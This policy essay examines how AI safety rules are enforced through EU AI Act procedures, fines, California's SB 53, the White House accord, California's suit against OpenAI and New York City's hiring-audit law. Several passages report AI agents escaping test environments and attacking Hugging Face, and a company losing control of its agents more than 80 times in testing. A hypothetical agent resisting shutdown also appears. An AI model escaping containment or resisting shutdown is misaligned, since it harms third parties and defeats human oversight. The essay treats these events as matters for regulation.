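The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, requires the Commission to specify the technical means and a time limit when it demands access to a model. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which should make it harder for the company to learn the test questions.

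The Commission chooses any outside experts. It considers the experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management and staff. The company can object with reasons, but it has no veto. This is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, where the plants did not choose their auditors.

If the Commission opens formal proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, the company gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore late replies. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts normally get the complete file, on condition that they don't share it, even with the company that hired them.

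The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to people's health, and initial evidence of an infringement. It can then keep a model off the market while it investigates. This is the closest thing in the AI Act to the immediate stop described above.

Closing a case takes a formal decision, but the Commission can reopen it if the company's measures fail, if the company breaks commitments that the Commission had made binding, if its information was misleading, or if the risk changes significantly. A company that promised to lock its release system and then bypassed the lock could therefore have its case reopened. The regulation sets no fixed date for a re-test, however, so someone has to take the initiative to check again.

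The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each information request, access request, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

On 12 October, the Commission published a separate draft of procedural rules that is easy to confuse with this regulation. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the draft covers AI systems rather than the models they run on. It would apply to systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and to AI features inside very large platforms. Like this regulation, it deals with access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules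 by the end of the year.

### The first information requests

Press reports disagree about when the Commission first used its powers and on whom. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the AI Office and saw the process from their side. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, which is when the Commission spoke publicly about the requests, not when it sent them.

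Reports differ on which companies were asked about what. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, while more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. Her account is more specific and probably the better guide, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Commission was examining the safety of 30 frontier developers. The Commission named none of the companies.

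The Commission asked some safety questions that an auditor might ask, such as how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, the step where an audit finding can most easily go unaddressed.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa-AFX. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The last question is about corrective action, although the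 Commission had not yet found a violation.

A violation of the EU AI Act may be hard to establish. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. A company can argue that the exemption protects such tests. The Commission could answer that the company failed to assess the risk of its research properly, and that the damage happened on other people's computers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find the exemption harder to invoke.

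On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Those requests were its only known formal action in the four months since its powers took effect. A Commission spokesman had warned in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

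### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in an answer to a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's July figure for the evaluation unit was 36. By either count, this is a small team for supervising companies that can each produce thousands of pages of evidence. METR needed three investigators and six days for a brief look at one incident.

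The EU AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

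In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups later urged EU leaders to use their full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Verification seems the more urgent request, since heavy fines are of little use if nobody detects the violations.

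### When breaking the rule pays

The deterrence sum for a dishonest auditor also works for a developer, with one more factor, because a regulator may learn of a violation and not punish it. Let d be the chance of detection, s the chance that a penalty follows, F its size and G the gain from the violation. A company that cares only about money will follow the rule if:

d × s × F > G

Illinois could fine a developer just over its $500 million revenue threshold at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The EU cap is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the same developer, 3% of turnover would be about $15 million, so the cap would be €15 million, or about $17 million at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

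Suppose releasing the fifth model nine days early earned the company an extra $2 million. If the chance of detection is 50% and a detected violation has a 40% chance of leading to a penalty, the company has a 20% chance of being penalized.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Combined chance needed to outweigh $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
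| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | 67% |
| EU AI Act | about $17 million | $3.4 million | 12% |

On these assumptions, only the European fine would deter the company. The difference between the European and Illinois fines grows with company size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's cap rises to $600 million, while the first fine in Illinois is still $1 million, which the company takes in as revenue in about 26 minutes. A large developer probably also gains more from nine extra days of sales, so the Illinois caps deter least where the most customers are at risk.

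The comparison is a little unfair to Illinois because its annual audits should make detection much more likely than in the EU, where an understaffed office has to know what to ask. A court might also count several violations, so five untested models could bring $13 million in fines, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. But even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not offset a $2 million gain from a single violation.

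Maximum fines are also a poor guide to actual fines, and the probabilities here are invented. No one can estimate them yet for the AI Act, because the Commission has not publicly fined a developer under it. A company may also fear other consequences more than the fine. If a fifth of the $500 million came from the EU, three months off the European market would cost $25 million in revenue, more than the maximum fine. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to that loss.

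The formula also treats the company as one person. In practice, a manager may get a bonus for releasing on time, while shareholders pay the fine two years later. A company could align their incentives by holding back part of the bonus until the auditor has closed any findings on the release. Other violations involve no calculation, because an engineer just forgot a step. A fine can't deter forgetting, but it can persuade the company to pay for a release system that catches missed steps.

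### Penalties and candour

Large fines can discourage companies from finding and recording their own violations, an effect the formula leaves out. An engineer who notices on release day that the tests are still running might normally write it in the team chat. If that message could later cost the company $17 million, a lawyer will advise staff to raise such problems by phone. The company might also look less hard for its own mistakes, list fewer incidents and argue over every finding. An auditor would then find fewer violations because fewer were recorded.

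This worry is strongest for voluntary disclosure. OpenAI told the public that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its alignment tests. If regulators treated such an announcement as an admission of a violation, the next company might shelve its model quietly, and competitors would not learn to look for the same fault.

The usual response is to reduce penalties for violations that a company reports and repairs promptly. American aviation has long done this for individuals. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential safety scheme within ten days can normally avoid the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

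For companies, the size of the discount matters. Let D be the penalty after disclosure. A company that has broken a rule will report it only if D is less than the fine it can expect by keeping quiet. But if D is also less than the gain, the company can break the rule on purpose, confess and keep a profit. A workable discount therefore has to satisfy both conditions:

G < D < d × s × F

With the European figures above, D would have to be between $2 million and $3.4 million. With the Illinois figures, no value works, because the expected fine for a company that stays silent is at most $0.6 million. A state in that position can encourage companies to confess or deter them from committing violations, but it can't do both unless it raises the fine, detects more violations or makes companies hand over what they gained. Lenient treatment of companies that confess therefore depends on credible penalties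 for those that don't.

Accidental violations are easier to deal with, since nobody planned to profit from them. The penalty could be zero if the company reports the problem before an auditor finds it, gives a complete account and passes the re-test. This waiver should cover only what the company disclosed, so that a company that reports a late signature can still be penalized for an untested model. It should also end if the same violation keeps recurring, and it should never prevent a regulator from ordering a stop or an injured person from suing.

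Concealing a violation should carry a larger penalty than the violation itself. European law only partly achieves this. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but the cap is the same as for the underlying breach, so a company that already expects the maximum fine may think it has little more to lose by lying. Adding a separate fine for the lie to the fine for the breach would give the company a reason to tell the truth.

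## What if a guideline does not say how it is enforced?

The Digital Services Act gives a platform one month to answer its auditor, and the AI Act caps the fines. Many AI guidelines contain nothing this specific. Some provide for an audit or a penalty, but not both. An outsider checking whether a company complied with one first has to work out which part is missing.

### California: a penalty but no audit

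California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, these are risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill sets no particular standards for managing them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

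The law does not require an outside audit. An earlier draft would have made developers hire a third party every year from 2030 to check that they followed their own safety protocols. According to the same committee's analysis of that draft, the delay was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

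If the company with five models had promised in its framework to finish testing before release, it would have broken SB 53 with the fifth model, but probably nobody would have noticed. The company must send the emergency office summaries of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But these summaries cover models used inside the company, so they need not mention a late test of a public release. If there is a 5% chance that the attorney general finds out and wins, the expected fine is at most $50,000.

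Even when a company behaves well, it is hard for outsiders to confirm this under SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). A good framework should produce this kind of pause, but SB 53 does not assign an outside auditor to check when the pause began, which work it covered, or whether the controls were ready when work resumed.

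Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's design as "trust but verify" in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. Singer and colleagues think California's early choices, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to build its capacity for assessment and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Contributors to the report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the emergency office, so they know the subject well but are no longer all outsiders.

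So far California has trusted companies more than it has checked them. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered any incident-reporting law. If specialist lawyers can't settle whether even such a well-known attack had to be reported, a company can easily decide that it has nothing to report.

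New York's RAISE Act also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and legislators there dropped an audit requirement too. Illinois kept its audit requirement, but its Act leaves gaps in what the public sees and in what happens after an audit produces a finding.

### The White House accord: an auditor but no finish date

The companies that signed the September accord are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December the White House published the dates they had agreed with its AI task force, which Stan lists:

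| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check whether the company has complied |

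The first four promises are firm enough to check. For example, a signed contract dated on or before 31 December would show that a company had kept the second. The fifth is not firm enough, because a company that aimed to hold a meeting but didn't hold it has still kept its promise.

The order of the dates is a bigger problem. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. The company writes those standards itself, and the board committee may review compliance with them on the day they take effect. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline by February without an auditor having examined any records. Since the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment.

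### Microsoft's draft code: rules for a model

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and plans to revise it to guide development from 2027.

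A tester could turn these rules into scenarios fairly easily. But the rules apply to the model, which can't pay a fine or promise to do better. If a Microsoft agent resisted shutdown, it would be unclear whether Microsoft had broken its code or built a faulty product. A rule for the company, such as "we will not release a model that resisted shutdown in testing", would settle this.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft intends to let outsiders check that it follows its code. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities. Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the alliance's teams could probably test the shutdown rule well. But Microsoft set up the alliance to research risks, and a university that finds a weakness has no authority to rule that Microsoft broke its code.

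### Six questions for any guideline

A reader can find such gaps in any guideline by asking:

1. **Who decides whether there was a breach?** The answer should be a named body, and not the team whose work is in question.
2. **On what evidence?** A right to see internal records is worth much more than a right to read published reports.
3. **By when?** There should be a date for the decision as well as for the first step.
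4. **Who is told?** The board, a regulator and the public may each get a different version.
5. **What follows?** This includes what happens if the company does nothing.
6. **Who may appeal?** A company needs a way to correct a mistaken finding, and outsiders need a way to challenge one that is too generous.

For the accord, the answers below come from the December deadlines.

| Question | SB 53 | White House accord | Microsoft's draft code |
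|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A court, if the attorney general sues | A committee of each company's board, if it meets | Unclear |
| On what evidence? | Published documents, incident reports and summaries; more by subpoena | Whatever the company gives its auditor | Unclear, though tests of the model would be the obvious source |
| By when? | 15 days for an incident report; no date for checking compliance | 31 December to hire the auditor; no date for a report | Revised code from 2027; date of any check unclear |
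| Who is told? | The public sees the framework; the emergency office gets incident reports | The board committee; no date for telling the public | Unclear |
| What follows? | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing binding | Perhaps retraining for the model; unclear for Microsoft |
| Who may appeal? | The company, through the courts | No stated procedure | Unclear |

SB 53 addresses every question in some way, but most of the relevant provisions apply only after the attorney general has decided to sue. Even information that reaches the state may not reach the governor or legislature, because the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, bars the emergency office from including anything in its reports to them that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

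The gaps in the accord would be the easiest to fill, because volunteers can agree on a procedure without waiting for a law. The six companies could add a clause like this:

By 30 June each auditor decides whether the company followed its published framework, and lists any records the company withheld. The company has 21 days to appeal a finding to a reviewer whom all the signatories have accepted. The auditor then sends the report to the board and the White House task force, and publishes a summary. If a material deviation is still unresolved 90 days later, the auditor publishes that too.

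A company could still walk away from this pledge, but the public would see it leave.

### California's suit against OpenAI

When a guideline has no enforcement of its own, officials and injured people can turn to general law. For example, on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

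The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws but not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community at large. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful business practice. But both cited laws are far broader than SB 53, and neither depends on whether the attack was a "critical safety incident".

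The claim about misleading statements matters most for guidelines because it lets a court enforce a company's own promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its monitoring was robust and its test environments were secure enough to contain its models. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that it failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards.

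Getting evidence has been slow. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An auditor with a right to all reasonably necessary materials could have routinely requested the full list of incidents before any lawsuit.

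Bonta's office is trying to improve its expertise. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff would help the office understand the records it receives, but it would still have to get them.

### The limits of lawsuits

A company can be sued for false statements only if it said something that can be shown to be false. If it says "We finish testing every model before release" and then releases a model before testing is finished, that statement is false. A competitor's promise that "leadership considers relevant safety information" is almost impossible to disprove. Companies that make clear promises are therefore the most exposed to the law on deception, which gives their lawyers another reason to prefer vague ones.

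The size of the penalty is also hard to predict. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). For one false statement made to 100,000 customers, the maximum penalty could be $10,000 if a court counted the statement as a single violation, or $1 billion if it counted one violation per customer.

Florida's suit also includes claims for negligence and for strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm even if it was careful. According to Boone, at least eight states are suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and gave dangerous medical advice. These claims require an injury. If the fifth model's finished test showed a low risk and nobody got hurt, no one could bring a negligence claim, even though the company had broken its promise. If the model did help someone build a weapon,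 the claim would come too late to protect the victims.

Private groups can use consumer law too. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking the same law that Bonta cites. But a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, and most of the people whom a dangerous test puts at risk have lost neither.

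### Customers, insurers, boards and insiders

A hospital that buys the fifth model could write into its contract that it must receive the finished test report before going live, may send its own auditor, and gets its money back if the report was false. The hospital could then bring a claim over any breach, even if no one had been injured. A single hospital lacks the bargaining power to dictate terms to a frontier developer, though a large government department might have it. Contracts also don't cover models without customers, including the experimental ones that attacked Hugging Face.

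A state has similar leverage when a company needs its consent. Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, in return for a binding agreement on security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico, reports that the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A binding agreement is much stronger than a pledge, but this one did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, and a state rarely gets the chance to demand one.

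Board review, which the accord also relies on, starts when a committee receives a report or asks for one. Directors can delay a release or dismiss a manager, which no outside auditor can do. But they usually know only what managers tell them, and they answer to the company rather than the public. An auditor who reports directly to the committee would give directors independent information but would not make them answerable to the public.

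Insurers have money at stake, so they may ask for an audit before they sell a policy or after a claim. This works best for common, moderate losses. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $100 million. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10,000 of it. Even a shallow audit costs far more than that, so the insurer has little reason to demand one for that risk.

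Whistleblowers can reveal a violation that no outsider would think to look for, but only if someone notices it and is willing to speak. SB 53 protects employees who disclose serious risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who notices that the fifth model's tests are still running would therefore need to check whether the law covers their job before telling anyone.

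Each new public ranking puts pressure on the companies it scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year. It recently warned that many of them were quietly walking back safety commitments, according to KQED. An outside scorer can notice when a company deletes a promise from its website, but can't tell from the website whether the company kept it. Companies can also ignore a bad score if their customers don't care about it.

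Contracts are the closest of these substitutes to an audit regime, because they can specify in advance who checks what and by when. Most of the others depend on an injury, a leak or a prosecutor who has time to take the case.

### Should enforcement come later?

Some guidelines leave enforcement open on purpose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but acting too late leaves the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence first. A 2025 law with a fixed list of tests might well have focused on biological weapons and missed agents that break out of their test environments.

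Companies also sign more readily when signing carries little risk. Six rivals joined the accord in September and accepted dates in December. Some might have refused a binding agreement with fines, though nobody can know. Now that they have signed, they would find it awkward to oppose a deadline for the auditors' reports.

The argument against waiting to specify enforcement is that it rewards vague promises. Companies that intend to do a great deal appear on the same list of signatories as those that intend to do nothing. A careful company pays for tests, delays releases and risks lawsuits over its precise wording, while its competitor gets the same credit for doing much less. Delay also gives opponents time to organise. In SB 53, audits that would have started in 2030 were dropped from the bill.

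The argument from learning is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that SB 53 will generate evidence about AI risks, as Singer and colleagues expect. But the state's emergency office did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable, so the details came from OpenAI's own announcements and from outside investigators.

Uncertainty about AI is a good reason to leave the safety standard open, such as how much help with a weapon is too much, but not the procedure for enforcing it. Naming the body that decides whether a breach has occurred and setting a date for its decision require no further research. Early audits would also show legislators which promises are too vague to check. The shortage of auditors justifies some delay, but a fixed starting date can allow for that. The draft of SB 53 set a starting date of 2030, which now looks too late.

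California may soon fill some of its gaps. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations also include independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

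The proposals give some support to starting with a light law and learning from it, since they came less than 14 months after SB 53 and cover much of what it lacks. They are still only recommendations, and legislators removed the audits from the last bill. The shutdown power will need especially clear rules on evidence and appeals. Officials acting on a mistaken report could cut off a model that a hospital depends on, and the hospital would need a quick way to object.

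## Have audits and published commitments changed what companies do?

California's legislators dropped the yearly audit requirement from SB 53 before it could be tested. New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, so there is a record of how employers, auditors and officials behave under such a law.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three conditions for using such a tool: a bias audit within the past year, public information about that audit, and notices to the people the tool assesses.

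The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose it selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum score. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can keep using it without breaking this law if it publishes the score, though it may be breaking other laws. Legislators hoped that publication would lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to choose fairer ones. An employer that skips the audit or doesn't publish the results faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

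### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and only 11 had posted both. Most of the employers were on the list because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

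This may not be mass disobedience, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. With the same software and applicants, the law applies if an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a CV 30% each, but not if it gives the interview 34% and the score and CV 33% each. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

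An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept it private, or posted it where nobody looks. Employers can also send the notices by email, where the students could not see them. Only some of these are violations. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside can establish whether the employer has complied.

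The problem is the denominator. Of the 391 employers, 267 had open jobs in the city, and 14 of those had posted an audit. If N of the 267 used tools that the law covers, the compliance rate is:

14 / N

The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 employers used such tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did. The count of 14 is also uncertain, because some employers may publish audits that the law doesn't require of them. One employer introduced its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool.

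The researchers learned very little by asking the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check. Two others supplied audits. Legislators could have avoided much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer in the city to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to explain why. An employer that declared nothing would then have been breaking the law.

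### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public collection, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The difference between the two results is smaller than it looks, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%.

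Many of the ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool passes 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, and 60% of the most successful group. The impact ratio is 0.83. But another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants falls to 50/150 and the ratio to 0.56. If it passed them all, the ratio rises to 1.11. For a group with n known applicants, s of them selected, and x applicants whose group nobody recorded, the true selection rate lies between:

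s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these bounds wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants. For 70% of the ratios, the true value could have been below 0.8. This figure assumes the worst case for every group, which can't be right for all of them at once. The share was 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

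Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law permits test data if an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores do not differ between groups on average, so the result would look much the same however biased the tool was.

An employer may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

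Pooling results across employers can hide large disparities at individual employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Across all applications, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

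The researchers then looked at each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, even after a statistical correction for testing so many positions. These positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. In a pooled figure, jobs in which the tool favours Black applicants can offset jobs in which it works against them, even though applicants for the latter are still disadvantaged. Employers could have met the law's requirements by publishing only the pooled figure, without revealing the adverse impact in individual jobs.

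The pymetrics data are good evidence of a weakness in the audit method. But they run from December 2018 to December 2022, before the law took effect, so they can't show whether the law has made hiring fairer.

### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025, the head of the city department that enforces the law told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints about it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that the city had provided no new resources to make up for this, and that the department would continue its "education-first approach".

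A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply with New York City's AI hiring law when applicants can't tell whether a tool covered by the law has assessed them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, of the enforcing department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found another reason for the lack of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

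The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". Department officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether an employer had broken the law.

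Some of the 17 problems may be minor. In 86% of the audits they studied, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. An omission like that probably harms no applicant. But the regulator found one problem where a second reader, using only the same public documents, found 17, and that doesn't give employers much reason to be careful.

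The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions were among Levine's early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

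The New York City Council's Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, orders research on how such tools affect employees. That research would be more useful if it also covered rejected applicants.

All this gives the city a better chance of enforcing the law than it had in 2023. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. Sending students back to the same 391 websites would be a cheap way to check whether employers have responded to the change.

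### Did employers change anything?

*Null Compliance* reports that one company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. If the company's account is accurate, this is a real change in conduct. It is unclear whether the change helped applicants, because the people who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires employers to publish the bias of human reviewers.

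Other employers seem to have responded by hiding results. One took down an audit that had shown impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, and did not answer when the researchers asked about it, though it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in the city. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for a legally required audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. If they are right, the published audits make the tools on the market look better than they are.

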